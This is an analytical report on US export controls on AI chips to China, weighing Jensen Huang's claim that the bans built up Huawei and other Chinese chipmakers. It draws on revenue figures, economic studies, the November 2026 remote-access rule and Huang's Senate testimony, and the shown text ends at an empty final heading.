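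Chinese developers have trained most of their models on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. It attributed this to buggy and poorly documented Chinese software as well as to the chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Rented Nvidia chips seem to have been important for Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came close to the leading American models in July 2026. Stanciuc writes that Kimi K3 exposed the gap in the export controls that lets Chinese companies use such chips abroad.

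At least one Chinese company, the delivery firm Meituan, claims to be an exception. It says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, which examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can train a large model. But 50,000 910Cs would amount to 38,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of Colossus 2, so it wouldn't show that China has enough chips to match the leading American developers.

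Estimates of America's overall computing power range from about seven times China's, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, to nine times, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026). For training alone, the Institute for Progress puts it at about 16 times. Yet the institute finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, and it credits distillation for much of this. A Chinese company evidently doesn't need as many chips as an American one to stay half a year behind it, but to catch up it probably needs many more than it has, because there would be no stronger model left to copy.

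### What the demand for Nvidia chips implies

The high prices Chinese buyers pay are the best evidence against Huang's remark, because buyers with all the chips they needed would not pay them. Mainland sellers' asking price for an H200 server in October 2026 works out at about $105,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. That is nearly four times what companies had agreed to pay Nvidia for the chip alone. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack and says that rentals abroad were also running short.

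Some Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips reflects a preference for them over Huawei's, especially for training, where switching to Huawei means rewriting software. Some buyers may also have been stocking up before the rules got tighter. But if preference were the only reason, Huawei would have unsold chips, and Epoch's estimates suggest that it sells about as many as it can get memory for.

Huang had a reason to say that China was well supplied, since Nvidia's sales can do little harm if China already has all the chips it needs. The prices suggest that it doesn't. Because Huawei is short of memory, most of the Nvidia chips that China imports in the next year or two would add to the country's computing power, as Huang's opponents have argued. His argument would get stronger if CXMT's factories grow as planned. Epoch calculates that, on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production,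 Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, several times as much computing power as all of China has today.

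## Whether Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have grown without the bans

Chinese chipmakers took over most of the sales that Nvidia lost, but they might have grown without any US ban. Jensen Huang is right about the cause only if, without the bans, Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, and Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have grown more slowly as a result. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence has to come from the years before the bans, the timing of the growth and similar cases.

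The answer also depends on which US rules one assumes were never imposed. The ban on Nvidia's chips removed Huawei's strongest competitor. Other rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, the best chipmaking machines and foreign memory. Without any of these rules, Huawei might now be making its Ascend chips at TSMC with the same technology as Nvidia, and could be a much stronger rival. The fair test of Huang's claim assumes that Nvidia can sell freely in China while the other restrictions stay in place.

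### China's chip programme before October 2022

China was subsidising its chip industry long before Washington restricted AI chips. In 2014 the government set up a national semiconductor fund with about 139 billion yuan, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in May 2024. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, so the US controls may have sped up spending that was already rising.

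Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, when Chinese companies could buy anything Nvidia made. In May 2019 Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, made by TSMC, that August. In 2020 Washington extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The sanctions contributed to a 29 percent fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026).

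ABC News traces the Chinese industry's rush towards self-sufficiency to the exclusion of Huawei in 2019, three years before the first ban on Nvidia's chips. Several of Huawei's rivals were also founded before that ban: Cambricon in 2016, Biren in 2019, and Moore Threads and MetaX in 2020. Their founders and investors evidently saw a market for Chinese AI chips while Nvidia was still selling its best ones in China.

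Huawei and its Chinese rivals had won very little of China's AI chip market by 2022. Nvidia says it still had 95 percent of Chinese sales that year, after eight years of state funding for China's chip industry and four years of Ascend chips. That supports Huang, but it is not conclusive, because Huawei had only about a year of production at TSMC between launching the Ascend 910 and losing access under the 2020 sanctions. Without those sanctions, Huawei might have taken a larger share from Nvidia by 2022.

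### How fast the Chinese chipmakers have grown

Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei had had a record year, but that was not quite true of the company as a whole. BNN Bloomberg puts Huawei's 2025 revenue at 880.9 billion yuan, up 2.2 percent from 2024 but about 1 percent below the 891 billion yuan of 2020.

Huang was almost certainly right about AI chips. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. That was only about 6 percent of the company's total revenue, so a boom in AI chips could easily go unnoticed in its overall results. Huawei expected about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already had. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the buyers, all of which also wanted Nvidia's chips.

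| Company | Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, all businesses | 2025 | 880.9 billion yuan | +2% |
| Huawei, all businesses | January–June 2026 | 467.8 billion yuan | +10% |
| Huawei, AI chips | 2026 (expected) | about $12 billion | +60% |
| Cambricon | January–September 2026 | 9.53 billion yuan | +107% |
| MetaX | January–March 2026 | 0.56 billion yuan | +75% |
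| Moore Threads | January–June 2026 | – | +147% |
| Enflame | January–June 2026 (company estimate) | – | +259% to +289% |
| Biren | 2025 | – | +207% |

The figures for the four smallest companies come from Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Investors have been as keen as customers. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong a month later.

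Huawei's financial results look like those of a company paying heavily to replace foreign technology, not one "flourishing in our absence", as Huang described it. Net profit fell 36 percent in the first half of 2026, to 23.8 billion yuan, after a 32 percent fall a year earlier. Its operations used 39.9 billion yuan in cash, after generating 31.2 billion in the first half of 2025. Much of this reflects more expensive parts, including memory for its phones, and a 25 percent rise in research spending.

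The growth rates of Chinese chipmakers are weaker evidence for Huang's claim than they appear, because demand for AI chips was growing fast everywhere. Nvidia's revenue rose 85 percent in the year to April 2026 with almost no licensed AI chip sales in China, and Huawei's 60 percent growth would be unremarkable in another country. But accelerator shipments in China rose only about 5 percent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, according to IDC. In units, Chinese chipmakers therefore grew mainly by replacing Nvidia rather than through growth in the overall market.

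Measured by revenue, Huawei replaced much less of Nvidia's business. It expects to add $4.5 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Nvidia earned slightly more than that from H20 sales to China in a single quarter, just before the April 2025 ban.

### When Cambricon took off

Cambricon is a better test than Huawei because AI chips are nearly its whole business. If the bans of October 2022 and October 2023 had immediately sent Nvidia's customers to Chinese suppliers, Cambricon's sales should have jumped in 2023 or early 2024. Instead, it had revenue of 185 million yuan in the first nine months of 2024 and lost 724 million yuan, according to Quartr's *Cambricon Technologies (688256) Q3 2024 earnings summary*.

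李 (2026) reports in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* that Cambricon's revenue for the same nine months reached 4.6 billion yuan in 2025 and 9.5 billion in 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026) puts revenue for the last quarter of 2025 at 1.9 billion yuan, which brings that year's total to about 6.5 billion. Quartr gives the annual growth as 453 percent, so 2024 revenue must have been about 1.2 billion. Nearly a billion of that came in the last three months of the year, more than five times as much as in the previous nine.

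Cambricon's sales took off at the end of 2024, while Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence. The jump came just after Chinese officials began urging companies to choose domestic chips, which suggests that Beijing's pressure mattered at least as much as the US bans. The earlier bans may also have had a delayed effect, since customers need time to test a new chip and adapt their software. Washington had also put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, which cut it off from TSMC, so US rules were limiting the company's ability to make chips while also giving it potential customers.

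Direct subsidies account for little of Cambricon's current profit. According to 李, the company received about 123 million yuan in government grants in the first nine months of 2026, against a net profit of 3.7 billion. State pressure on its customers is probably worth far more than the grants, but it doesn't appear in the accounts.

### What economists have found about export controls

Economists have studied whether earlier export controls raised Chinese innovation. The study closest to Huang's argument, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

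The rule makes a good natural experiment because Washington first planned to restrict 77 categories of product and then left out 18. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the ones left out. They followed both groups from 2000 to 2013 and measured how much more one changed than the other:

- Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so companies could not fully replace American goods with other foreign ones.
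- Research spending by the importers rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent.
- Patent applications related to the restricted products rose by 361 percent among Chinese companies that made such products and supplied the importers.

Huawei and Cambricon correspond to the last group, since they make the kind of product that Washington restricted. Alibaba and ByteDance correspond to the importers, and both now design their own AI chips, which parallels the importers' response. Chips that Chinese internet companies designed for themselves already had 20 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, according to TrendForce estimates that Deng reports.

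The 361 percent increase starts from a low base. It amounts to an extra 0.07 patent applications per supplier per year, which implies a rise from about two a year for every 100 suppliers to about nine. Liu and colleagues had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they used the 2014 network for all the earlier years. A company that became a supplier because of the rule would count as if it had been one all along, which could exaggerate the effect.

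There are other reasons for caution. When the researchers matched each affected importer with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents was. The US government had also chosen which products to leave out based partly on their military value and on whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of importers differed from the start. And although the affected importers did more research, their sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group.

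Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 companies on the US Entity List with similar companies not on it between 2012 and 2024. Being put on the list cut revenue by an average of 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five.

At first sight this contradicts Liu and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. A company can spend more on research because it has lost its suppliers, and shrink for the same reason. Albertson and colleagues themselves cite four studies in which listed companies did more research or patenting. (Patenting seems to have fallen among listed companies that used to work with American inventors.)

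The figures are also weak evidence about Huawei itself. Before they were listed, the companies in the sample averaged about 700 million yuan in revenue, less than a thousandth of Huawei's. Huawei's revenue fell after the sanctions and had almost recovered by 2025, whereas the typical listed company was still falling behind five years after listing. Albertson and colleagues needed at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded companies that closed quickly and so would understate the losses. They also couldn't see whether companies moved business to new, unlisted affiliates, in which case the true losses would be smaller.

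Evidence from whole fields of technology gives Huang's claim less support. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications filed in China in fields that Washington restricted with those in other fields. Only American applications changed significantly, falling by 12 to 40 percent. If the restrictions had set off a broad surge of Chinese invention in those fields, applications by Chinese companies should have risen.

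*Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect that Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have grown with or without export controls. It studied Chinese patents in technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical and found that giants such as Huawei did not dominate them. Universities played a key part, and fewer than one patent in ten involved an inventor with American experience or training. These findings don't directly measure the effect of the bans, but restrictions on one company's chips are unlikely to have created such a broad research base.

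*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) modelled a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. American companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, while mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would together gain $62 billion. Long works for ITIF, which opposes broad chip controls, and a larger Chinese gain would have better supported that position. But her model covers all chips. Samsung can replace American memory chips, whereas no Korean or European company sells a rival to Nvidia's accelerators, so Chinese makers should gain a bigger share of the AI chip market.

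None of this research isolates the effect of banning Nvidia's chips. The US restricted all advanced AI chips together, so there is no similar unrestricted product to compare them with, and Huawei has taken so much of the market that there are too few companies for a statistical comparison. A company can also hold a patent without being able to make a working chip, let alone mass-produce it.

Older, simpler chips come closest to a comparison group, because Chinese companies can still buy them from abroad. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the shift to Chinese suppliers since 2022 has been clearest in these chips. China's capacity to make them grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, to about half the global total. Most of those years came before the AI chip bans, and subsidies explain that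 part of the growth better than export controls do.

Yet CSIS also reports that companies are now switching as a hedge against future controls. In a 2022 article by Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, an investor at a state-owned fund said that even companies outside the controls should consider buying more equipment from Chinese or other non-American suppliers. If fear of further bans drives such purchases, the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers even in markets that Washington has left open, and comparing open and restricted markets will understate the controls' effect.

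### Moving from CUDA to Huawei's software

A ban can also have lasting effects through software, if it pushes developers to do the work of leaving CUDA.

Most AI developers don't write CUDA code directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into standard operations and runs each one with a small program, called a kernel, that Nvidia has tuned for its chips. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, and an adapter lets PyTorch pass operations to CANN instead. A simple model may then run on Huawei's chips with few changes.

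Moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips becomes hard when it relies on non-standard code. Leading developers write their own kernels to speed up the slowest parts of a model, and they have to rewrite these for Ascend. Engineers also have to replace the software that moves data between chips, fit the model into a different arrangement of memory and check that the new chip's results match the old one's. Small numerical differences may not matter when a chatbot answers a question, but over weeks of training they can add up and ruin a model.

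DeepSeek has found it much easier to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to train them. It failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on the chips, but on 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run models on them, according to Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The code covers kernels, communication between chips, memory and scheduling, and already runs DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model for users. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, users typically wait 277 milliseconds for the first token and then receive about 138 a second, which is easily fast enough for a commercial service. Because the code is public, other companies can skip much of the work.

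Zhipu, another Chinese model developer, has gone further with training. Washington put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and a year later Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's chips and software. An image generator needs far less computing power than a leading language model, so this shows that training on Ascend is possible, but not that it works at the largest scale.

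MiniMax has taken a different approach by considering Chinese chips when it designs a model. Its M4, released on 4 December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 2.74 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 22 chips with the 910C's 128 gigabytes. The links between chips therefore affect speed as much as the chips do. Huxiu reports that MiniMax designed the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, with Huawei's 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 systems in mind. This should help M4 run well on Chinese hardware, but it isn't evidence that MiniMax trained it there.

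These cases support Huang's warning about developers better than the sales figures do. DeepSeek and MiniMax would have had little reason to spend scarce engineering time on Ascend if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Huxiu's article explains why the effect can build on itself. Chinese chips used to have too few real users to expose their faults and too little steady income to pay for fixing them, but now each large customer finds bugs that Huawei can fix for the next one.

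The shift is far from complete. The same companies keep trying to buy and rent Nvidia chips, and a developer that maintains code for both Nvidia and Chinese chips can move work back to Nvidia fairly easily. MiniMax's approach makes its models less dependent on any single type of chip, including Huawei's.

### Huawei's AI chip sales abroad

Huang also said in May 2026 that Huawei was exporting its technology. For AI chips, the record consists almost entirely of bids and plans.

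| Place | What Huawei or the buyer has proposed | Latest reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centres | Bid in August 2026, followed by a US counter-offer |
| Malaysia | Ascend 910Cs for a $494 million national AI project | Under evaluation in September 2026 |
| Gulf states | Ascend chips for data centres | Over a year of unsuccessful attempts by August 2026 |
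| Latin America | Ascend chips in Huawei's cloud business | Under consideration in June 2026 |

The most detailed proposal is for Egypt. Huawei offered to build the data centres within 12 months, with 1,408 of its 950DT chips for training models and another 600 chips for running them, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). Even if all 2,008 were 950s, they would have the computing power of only about 1,000 Nvidia H100s. That is roughly 0.1 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

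The contract was small, but the State Department began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Pixel Magazine says the order might matter because it would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres outside China, and Huawei could have used it to persuade other governments. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) makes the narrower claim that the order would have been the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascends.

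Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, and he and President Sissi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI. But the title of Lee (2026), *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, suggests that Huawei did not win the main deal.

Malaysia may be the better prospect. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei's chips, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Trump administration officials had warned against buying this equipment a year earlier. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that Malaysia had announced no decision and the number of chips was unclear. Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, reports that if Malaysia goes ahead, it will be the first foreign government known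 to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America said only that the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Huang's remark was therefore premature in May 2026 if he meant AI chips. Huawei has had few chips to spare and Washington has lobbied against the sales, so the lack of deliveries doesn't prove that foreign buyers dislike Ascend. But no completed sale yet supports Huang's forecast that a Chinese alternative will spread around the world. The Egyptian bid is a sign that Huawei now expects to have enough of its newer chips to offer some abroad.

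### How the bans pulled in opposite directions

Part of Huang's claim is fairly secure. Chinese companies would have bought many more Nvidia chips if both governments had let them, since they ordered more than two million H200s when they thought they could get them. It is less clear that Huawei would have sold fewer chips as a result. A simple relationship explains why:

Chips sold = the smaller of chips ordered and chips made

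Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Suppose Chinese companies would order 3 million from Huawei with Nvidia shut out. If Nvidia's return halved those orders, Huawei would still sell all 1.5 million, so the ban would have gained it no sales. If orders fell to 1 million, the ban would account for 500,000 of Huawei's sales, or a third of its output. The order figures are hypothetical, since nobody knows how many orders Huawei would lose.

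In 2026, supply appears to limit Chinese AI chipmakers' growth more than demand does. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders. Cambricon's inventory more than doubled in nine months, to 11.7 billion yuan, and its advance payments to suppliers quadrupled. Companies stock up and prepay like this when they worry about getting parts, though 李 points out that Cambricon could be left with unsold chips if demand weakens. With supply this tight, letting Nvidia back in would probably have lowered Huawei's prices before it reduced the number of chips Huawei sold.

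Washington meant the equipment controls to limit China's chip supply. According to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024), one aim of the October 2022 rules was to keep Chinese companies from moving to more advanced transistor designs, starting with FinFET. That aim had partly failed before the rules took effect, since SMIC was already making FinFET chips. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China's several hundred older lithography machines to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. They want Washington and its allies to stop China from buying, upgrading or servicing such machines. For now, memory limits supply more than processor dies do, and the controls have worked better on memory.

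The US chip bans sent Huawei customers, but US controls on memory, machines and foreign factories stopped it from serving many of them. In the short run the controls seem to have had the stronger effect, because Huawei sells far fewer and weaker chips than it could if TSMC still made them. That may change over time, because Huang's argument about protected markets applies to memory as much as to AI chips. Chinese memory makers now have a customer in Huawei that can't easily buy from South Korea. Once they can meet its needs, the orders created by the chip bans will start to become extra sales.

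Huawei would probably have kept developing its Ascend chips without the bans. It spent 121 billion yuan (about $18 billion) on research in the first half of 2026, more than twice what it earned from AI chips in all of 2025. Its phone and telecoms equipment businesses can pay for new Ascends even if Nvidia takes most of the customers. Cambricon has no comparable businesses to fund its chips. Its research spending equaled 91 percent of its revenue in 2024 and only 18 percent in 2025, after sales rose sharply. If Nvidia had stayed in the market and Beijing had let companies buy freely, Cambricon and the newer start-ups would have been in much greater danger than Huawei, the company Huang talks about most.

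## The end of Nvidia's licensed sales in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China, although the US government still allowed the sales. Two days later the government began restricting the rental of Nvidia chips abroad, which Chinese AI developers depended on far more than the licensed sales. Jensen Huang had long predicted that Chinese companies would turn to Huawei and its rivals if they couldn't get Nvidia's chips, and by early December some were reportedly planning to. By then Huang had resigned over a scandal, returned to his job and spent about 15 hours answering questions from Congress.

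### Huang's resignation and return

Early in November, news reports linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia chips. According to *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, the reports said that the two had an affair and that US intelligence officials suspect her of being a Chinese spy. Megaspeed is separately accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

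Huang has admitted the affair. In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee, he wrote that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, that he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that the US government never briefed him about her. He also wrote that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

Nvidia's board at first turned down Huang's offer to return. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said it "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 22 November President Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the next day the board voted for it unanimously. The board said input from the US government had made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted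 them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

Trump also said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump was not neutral, since he had just campaigned for Huang's return. His support may not last. Huxiu reports that during the week of the hearings he told the New York Times that new information could easily change his mind. Huang therefore has less freedom to attack American policy than he had in May, when he was the undisputed head of the company and on good terms with the White House.

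### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress announced the halt on an earnings call while Huang was out of office. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter just ended, but she said "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jones spoke only generally of "national security dynamics" that were changing Nvidia's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

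The new US rule probably didn't directly cause Nvidia to end its licensed sales. The rule's summary lists no change to the January 2026 policy, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews H200 exports case by case. Beijing's import limits are a more likely reason, since about 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval and Nvidia had little reason to send more. But Beijing was still letting in small numbers, so its limits don't fully explain why Nvidia stopped altogether. Nvidia may also have had political reasons, because several congressional committees were investigating its dealings with China and even a legal shipment would have looked bad.

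In May, Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "evacuated" the Chinese market, but two governments were keeping the company out at the time. The word fits November better, because neither government had ordered Nvidia to stop selling there.

The halt may have had little effect on Chinese buyers at first. If Beijing approved the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the mainland would get many times more than it had received all year, without another shipment from Nvidia. But it isn't clear who owns those chips. Nvidia had reported less than $3.3 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China since the spring, enough for about 120,000 H200s at $27,000 each, so it can't have recorded sales for most of the 600,000. If Nvidia still owns the rest, the halt could keep them in Hong Kong even if Beijing approves them.

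### The November rule on remote access

Until November a Chinese company could usually rent Nvidia chips that it couldn't legally buy, as long as the chips stayed in another country. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts this by controlling which data centres may receive the chips. (It calls AI "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

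Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centres in any foreign country. If a data centre takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence.

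The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips that reaches the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Nvidia's B300 is about 2.5 times as fast, so about 300 of them, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, are enough to reach the threshold. The threshold exempts small customers but applies to anyone training a large model.

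The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might try to rent 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. That could work for running models, because each site can serve its own users, but it would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

The bureau will review licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one risk restrictions on future exports to them. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

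The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Nvidia reportedly went further and told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports that the affected projects include one by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance.

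The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their chips made abroad. Foreign factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is on an approved list, and Chinese designers now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. TSMC has since suspended some of their advanced orders and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip. Washington has therefore given Chinese AI companies a new reason to buy Chinese chips while making some of those chips harder to produce.

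*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but US officials were already looking into China's overseas rentals in August. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. This suggests that the White House had taken closer control of a policy that the Commerce Department normally runs.

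### Bills in Congress

An administration can withdraw the new rule, and companies can challenge it in court. The law firm Morrison Foerster already calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would give the government explicit power to control remote access. On 30 November Nvidia said it supported legislation to put the rule on a firm legal footing. This was a concession from a company that had spent years lobbying for looser controls, but a fairly small one, because the rule was already in force.

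The other main bill, the MATCH Act, would press allied countries to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. It matters more to Huang's claim about Huawei because tighter equipment controls would limit how many chips SMIC can make to replace Nvidia's. The remote access bill would mainly affect how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies can use.

Nanos and colleagues described both bills as still pending on 4 December. Any bill that has not become law when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that Huang's reinstatement "underscores the need for Congress to act", and Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of Huang's harshest critics, is due to take over the Banking Committee in the new year. The political mood favours tighter controls, but either bill could still fail.

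### The Senate hearing

Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after a House interview that lasted nearly 12 hours. In the interview he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that senators of both parties pressed him on chip diversion.

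In his written statement, Huang accepted that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. "But I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," he wrote, calling the problem "too complex". According to CBS News, he used to say he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

Senators contrasted that record with his testimony. According to Huxiu, Warren cited an October 2026 statement in which Huang said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She said he must have counted them with his eyes closed, and asked whether he had deliberately misled Congress by saying there was no evidence of diversion. In her opening remarks, as transcribed by Hendrix, she accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people".

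Huang's account of Megaspeed makes the October statement harder to defend. He told the senators that Nvidia had put the company on an internal stop-sale list in June 2025 because Megaspeed wouldn't let inspectors see some unopened equipment. He said he learned the specific reason only after the decision. Refusing an inspection is at least a warning sign, and Huang had been telling the public there was nothing to worry about. The October statement doesn't strictly contradict what he told the senators, because Nvidia might have completed its count later.

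In his main denial, Huang wrote that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of passing them on to China. This doesn't rule out customers who diverted chips without Nvidia realising. Huang said that Nvidia knows its direct customers but can't easily track their customers. It usually sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies, which may rent the chips to somebody else. Nvidia now wants overseas cloud companies to adopt Fleet Intelligence, a technology for checking a chip's identity and location.

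Huang's written statement does not mention Huawei, although he had warned the House about Huawei's protected market two days earlier. The hearing was about compliance, so the omission does not mean he had changed his mind. He repeated in person that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to almost nothing, and said this was against America's long-term interests.

Huang's answer to Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, complicates that claim. She asked whether a Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips in Singapore remotely can develop substantially different AI from one that owns the chips. Huang said there was basically no difference and that earlier US policy had allowed remote access by design. If he is right, Nvidia hadn't lost its Chinese users as completely as it had lost its licensed sales. Part of the market had moved to Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese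 developers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips. The controls before November had done much less to cut those developers off from Nvidia than Huang's market share figures suggest.

The same answer makes the November rule a better test of his prediction than the earlier bans, because Chinese companies now stand to lose the chips they rent as well as the ones they wanted to buy.

### Where Chinese demand went

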